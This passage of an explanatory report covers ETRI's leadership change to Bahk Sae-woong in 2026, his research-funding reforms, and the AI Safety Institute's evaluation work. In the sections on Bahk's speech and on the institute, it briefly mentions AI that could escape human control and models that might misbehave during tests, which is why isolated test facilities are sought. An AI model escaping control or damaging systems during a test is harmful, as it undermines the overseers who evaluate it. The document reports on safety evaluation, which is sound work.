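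The conflict of interest is a better argument against placing the institute at ETRI. Unlike NIST and Japan's promotion agency, ETRI competes to build large AI models. In a November 2026 interview, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), Kim said that the institute carried out the safety evaluation for the national foundation model project, which ETRI had joined with NC AI. So one part of ETRI was responsible for the safety evaluation of a competition in which another part had a stake.

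There is no evidence that this affected a result. But Kim said in January 2025 that the institute would keep its evaluation results confidential, and if it has done so, outsiders cannot check. A separate institute would remove this conflict, but it would still depend on funding from the science ministry, which also pays for the foundation models and wants them to succeed.

Moving the institute to a new host would not fix some of its main weaknesses. It cannot approve or stop the release of a model, and it has no guaranteed access to models before release, which Kim hoped to obtain through diplomacy and new rules. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from an American technology think tank, recommends amending Article 12 so that the institute may test AI systems already in use and publish its findings. On balance, ETRI was a reasonable choice for a quick start in 2024, but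 the choice became harder to defend once ETRI entered the foundation model project in 2025.

### How Bang's term ended

Bang was still president in July 2025, according to ETRI. If Bang took office in mid-December 2022, the three-year term ended in mid-December 2025, but the NST did not name a successor until May 2026. Daum's *Two SNU professors named new presidents of ETRI, KRICT* gives the new term as 20 May 2026 to 19 May 2029, and Digital Today reports that Bahk Sae-woong was inaugurated on the first day.

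That leaves about five months, during which Bang most likely stayed on, as outgoing presidents do at the railroad institute. No public document confirms this or names an acting president, and none shows whether Bang wanted a second term or whether the board considered one. Second terms were rare. Kim Bong-su reported in *Kim Jang-sung Reappointed as Director of Korea Research Institute* that when the board reappointed the head of the Korea Research Institute of Bioscience and Biotechnology because of an excellent evaluation, it was only the second such case since the NST began.

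Lee Jae-myung's government took office in June 2025, so politics may have played a part in replacing Bang. The delay alone is weak evidence of that, because similar delays had occurred without a change of government. The Asia Business Daily reported that in April 2024 the institutes for materials science and fusion energy also had heads whose terms had run out, and that the materials institute was advertising for a successor a second time. The timing was awkward for ETRI, which hosts the AI Safety Institute, because its president's term had probably already expired when the AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026.

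## Bahk Sae-woong since May 2026: fewer, larger projects and AI safety

On 19 May 2026, at its 242nd regular meeting, the NST's board chose Bahk Sae-woong, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Seoul National University, to succeed Bang. His term runs to 19 May 2029. NST chair Kim Young-sik was to hand over the letter of appointment the next day, according to Asia Business Daily's *NST Appoints Seung Park and Seokmin Shin as Heads of ETRI* (2026). This was the first ETRI appointment under Lee Jae-myung, but the previous government, under Yoon Suk-yeol, had chosen Kim as chair. That makes it harder to see Bahk as simply the new government's candidate, though its vice-ministers probably had votes too.

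Bahk has spent most of his career on communications networks. He earned two degrees in electrical engineering at Seoul National University and, in 1991, a doctorate in systems engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, according to DigitalToday. He was a senior researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Since 1994 he has been a professor at Seoul National University, where he also ran the office in charge of information systems. He is a former president of the Korean Institute of Communications and Information Sciences, and Daum describes him as one of the country's leading scholars of wireless networks.

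Nothing in these accounts suggests that Bahk had worked at ETRI before, and it is unclear who else was on the shortlist. The NST usually puts three names to the board. In August 2026, its screening committee picked three for the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, including a senior researcher from the institute and a professor from Sejong University, as 박 (2026) reported in *한국원자력연구원장 3배수에 임채영·정우식·최기용 박사 선정*. On the day it appointed Bahk, the board also appointed a Seoul National University chemist to head the Korea Research Institute of Chemical Technology. The board was therefore willing to hire professors in 2026, so choosing Bahk needn't mean it was unhappy with ETRI's own candidates.

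### Priorities in the inaugural speech

Bahk took office on 20 May with a promise that ETRI would use AI and digital technology to open "a warm world where people live together". He named three strategic areas within AI:

- **Safe AGI.** This would be artificial general intelligence (AGI) that doesn't cause serious harm or escape human control.
- **Sovereign AI.** This usually means AI that a country can build and run itself, without depending on foreign companies for models, data or chips.
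- **On-device AI.** These systems run on a phone, car or robot instead of sending data to a distant data centre.

DigitalToday lists the three terms without Bahk's definitions. This matters most for "safe AGI", which could mean research on keeping very capable systems under control, or just a general-purpose model that gives fewer harmful answers.

In the rest of the speech, Bahk promised work in areas more familiar to ETRI, including 6G networks with AI built in, satellite communications, immersive media, and physical AI, which controls robots and other machines in the real world. He also promised to lower the barriers between departments and to learn from failed research. Safety was one of many items, but Bahk included it from his first day, whereas Kim Myung-joon's 2019 plan had not initially included it.

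### The targets for 2030

Bahk presented the full plan to about 500 people at ETRI's annual conference in Seoul on 1 September, and again at his first press conference on 30 September. The main figures come from *박세웅 원장 "2030년까지 국내 탑티어 논문 20% ETRI가 점유할 것"* (박, 2026).

| Measure | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission-oriented share of ETRI's research | 22% | – | 90% |
| Competitive contracts' share of ETRI's research | 78% | – | about 10% |
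| Share of wages that the direct grant covers | 26% | 41% | near 100% |
| ETRI's share of South Korea's top-tier papers | – | – | 20% |

Bahk told reporters that ETRI had been running about 600 projects a year with an average budget of around 1 billion won ($720,000), according to iNews24's *박세웅 ETRI 원장 "발전성 낮은 연구 줄이고, 피지컬 AI '지능'에 집중"* (2026). That is one project for every three or four of its roughly 2,000 researchers. Bahk said critics had compared ETRI's researchers to salespeople working to make a living. He cited a survey in which researchers spent only 37% of their working hours on research, and blamed proposals and reports for much of the rest.

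Bahk wants to gather these projects into large national missions in five fields. Herald Economy's *박세웅 ETRI 원장, ‘임무형 R&D’ 90% 전환…“ETRI만의 필살기 만들겠다”* (2026) lists them as AI, physical AI, "three-dimensional" communications (networks that join ground and satellite links), spatial technology, and ADX, ETRI's term for using AI to transform industry and public services. The AI work includes a foundation model that handles several kinds of data, such as text and images, and an "AI co-scientist" to help with research. Bahk argued that ETRI should stop doing a little of everything and master a few technologies that no other institute could supply.

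Asked for an example of what would shrink, Bahk named autonomous driving and said that ETRI would cut long-running contract work with little future. After visiting Chinese robotics companies, he concluded that China was well ahead in robot bodies, with 200 to 300 firms competing. But he thought their robots still had trouble touching people or handling objects, and that solving this would take another five to ten years. ETRI would therefore work on robot intelligence and build a platform that several kinds of machine could share.

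Under the "Borderless Player" scheme, ETRI selects individual researchers who work across departments and fields and lets them spend 80% of their research time on work they direct themselves. If research still takes up only 37% of their working hours, that comes to about twelve hours in a forty-hour week, so the scheme will help much more if Bahk also cuts the paperwork. ETRI also plans to judge papers and patents by quality instead of number.

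### Why the end of the project-based system matters

Bahk could not have set these targets under the old rules, which tied part of researchers' wages to contracts. Once the direct grant covers an engineer's whole salary, ETRI can move that engineer to a larger project without having to find other money for their wages.

The government made that change for all the institutes, not just ETRI. It is funding "strategic research projects" in place of competitive contracts. The institutes plan and carry out these projects to secure key technologies or solve industrial and social problems, according to 김 (2026), in *[ETRI, 출연연 전략연구사업 앞장]전략연구사업 비중 40%...임무형 R&D에 역량 집중*. The headline gives the projects a 40% share. That figure is probably for a coming year, since all of ETRI's mission-oriented work made up only 22% in September.

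If ETRI's research spending stays near 600 billion won a year, going from 22% to 90% means moving about 410 billion won out of competitive contracts, or four times ETRI's direct grant in 2024. Bahk can propose missions for that money, but only the government can provide it. The signs so far are good. At the September conference, science ministry official Park Tae-wan cited a research budget of 14.1 trillion won for 2027 and said ETRI's role would grow.

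The new system gives ETRI's president more power over staff, but perhaps not much more over research topics. The ministry used to fund hundreds of small projects. It will now fund a few large ones and is likely to follow each closely. Bahk was more optimistic, telling the Electronic Times in November that the change would benefit the whole country, not only ETRI.

ETRI expects a difficult transition. Old contracts may end before new missions are ready, and 박 reports that ETRI will fund internal projects to fill the gap. Even in 2027, ETRI will have to find 59% of wages outside the direct grant, so many researchers will still need contracts while managers ask them to plan missions.

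The mission-oriented share could rise partly because ETRI relabels existing projects, which happens easily when an institute has to reach 90% in four years. The target for papers is hard to judge without knowing ETRI's current share and which journals and conferences count as top-tier. Bahk's term ends in May 2029, so unless the board reappoints him, someone else may have to answer for the 2030 results.

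Bahk's royalty target is also hard to reconcile with the promise of freedom from short-term results. He told iNews24 that ETRI earned around 60 billion won a year from its technology and should earn more than 100 billion. The earlier three-year total averages about 34 billion a year, so either income has risen sharply or ETRI is counting differently. Bahk plans to file two or three times as many high-quality patents abroad while cutting weaker filings, and expects results in about three years. Researchers who must produce top papers and valuable patents while carrying out a national mission may feel almost as much pressure as those who had to win contracts.

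### New laboratories, advisers and roles

Bahk began the reorganisation before he presented the plan. On 6 July ETRI named Yoo Won-pil to head the physical AI laboratory, Lee Moon-sik to head three-dimensional communications and Park Jun-hee to head ADX. Yeon Seung-jun became head of the strategic research planning group, which is to plan large projects for the whole institute. This is probably the same Yeon who co-wrote several of ETRI's AI strategy papers in 2020, so the planning group may have more continuity with Kim Myung-joon's presidency than the new appointments suggest. On 18 August ETRI named Kim Kang-ho to run the AI laboratory.

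The new laboratories closely match Bahk's five fields. An earlier version of ETRI's *Organization* page lists the AI and metaverse laboratories from Bang's time, but none for physical AI. Many engineers still have old contracts to finish, as they did after the 2019 reorganisation.

In November ETRI appointed two professors from KAIST, the science and technology university in Daejeon, as special advisers: Chong Song, who heads its graduate school of AI, and Choi Sung-hyun, a specialist in mobile networks. They advise researchers and, where needed, help with research planning and technology strategy, according to 박 (2026), in *KAIST 정송·최성현 교수, ETRI AI·입체통신 특임고문에*. Bahk brought them in because, in his view, technology moves too fast and crosses too many fields for ETRI to rely on its own people. ETRI plans to add advisers for the other three fields. The plan has no separate adviser for AI safety,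 though it could come under AI.

In the same month ETRI redefined its "roles and responsibilities", the document that states what the institute is for. ETRI now has six main roles, centred on AI, next-generation communications and other advanced digital technology. The first is to develop core AI technology that everyone can trust and use. This covers home-grown AI and safety technology, computing for AI data centres, new AI chips and security (김, 2026, *AI, 차세대 통신 중심 R&R 재정립*). The second is to develop physical AI that can work alongside people.

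So AI safety technology is now part of ETRI's first official role, which gives a laboratory head a good argument when asking for staff or money. But the stated aim of that role is national technological sovereignty, and the role also covers models, chips and data centres, which all cost much more and bring in royalties. How much ETRI will spend on safety under this role is not public. The second role makes Bahk's remark about autonomous driving harder to interpret, because it includes intelligence for "autonomous mobile machines" as well as robots. Perhaps ETRI means delivery robots and drones, or the cuts will be smaller than they sounded in September.

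### The AI Safety Institute under Bahk

Kim Myung-joo was already director of the AI Safety Institute when Bahk took office. Kim's term runs until November 2027, about halfway through Bahk's, so the choice of the next director will be the first chance to see how much say Bahk has. The science ministry led the selection in 2024. Reports of Bahk's September announcements by 박, Herald Economy and iNews24 don't mention the institute, perhaps only because Bahk considers it the responsibility of Kim and the ministry.

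The institute reached a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI in June 2026, within six weeks of Bahk's inauguration. Work on it had probably begun before Bahk arrived, because it built on the ministry's earlier agreement and such agreements take time to negotiate. A memorandum of understanding normally binds neither side. Its value for testing will depend mostly on what OpenAI chooses to share.

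In June the institute also decided to publish the results of its safety evaluations in stages, for Korean, foreign and open-source models, according to ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (2026). It had kept them private since it opened. Publishing them could ease the conflict of interest that arose when ETRI joined the national foundation model project. If the institute publishes enough detail, outsiders can check whether it held a model that ETRI helped build to the same standard as others.

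The safety evaluation for that project is the institute's most prominent work on Korean models. In November Kim told ZDNet Korea that the institute had also taken part in evaluations for the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly before they deployed AI. It had also worked with a research body in Singapore to study how to test the safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by running programs or using outside services.

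Kim supports testing in Korea because the same model can get different safety results in Korean and in English, so a good score abroad doesn't guarantee that it will be safe for Korean users. He also wants to align the institute's methods with those of other countries so that companies don't have to repeat similar tests in each one.

AI agents are harder to test. A model's answers to set questions reveal little about what it will do with access to files or payments, so the institute has to watch it complete whole tasks in a simulated environment. To test the risk of cyberattacks, for example, evaluators have to see whether a model can find a weakness, get into a system and reach its target. These tasks are long and have to be run many times, which takes more computing power and money.

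Kim doesn't think the institute can do all of this alone. He wants private firms to specialise, because testing whether a model helps make dangerous chemicals takes different knowledge from testing whether it is addictive for teenagers. Some private testing already takes place. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, describes visits to both the institute, which is building the national evaluation system, and Selectstar, a company that looks for weaknesses in AI services that businesses already use.

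The institute's two biggest needs are largely outside Bahk's control. The first is access to models before their release. Developers don't give the institute access just because it wants to run a test, Kim said. Companies can grant access voluntarily. Otherwise, the institute would need the ministry or the National Assembly to act, and for foreign companies it would probably also need some help from their governments.

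The second need is a test facility cut off from outside networks, so a model that misbehaves during a test can't damage other systems. Kim has asked the government for one, with computers and testing tools that Korean companies could share. ETRI might provide a site or engineers, but the government decides whether to pay for it.

On 12 November the ministry and the institute launched a group of 80 volunteers who report AI errors and risks. The institute checks the reports and shares them with the companies concerned. It hopes to open a website in early 2027 where anyone can submit reports.

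Bahk can still help the AI Safety Institute in at least two ways. He plans to expand ETRI's private cloud of GPUs, the chips that run most AI, and could reserve part of it for the institute's longer tests. He could also lend the institute more people. That was expensive when an engineer's wages depended on contracts, but it will get cheaper each year as the direct grant covers more of those wages.

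Bahk also wants ETRI to do more joint research with large foreign technology companies, according to Herald Economy. Good relations with those companies might make it easier for Kim to get early access to their models. But they would also give ETRI a reason to avoid embarrassing its partners just as the AI Safety Institute begins to publish its results.
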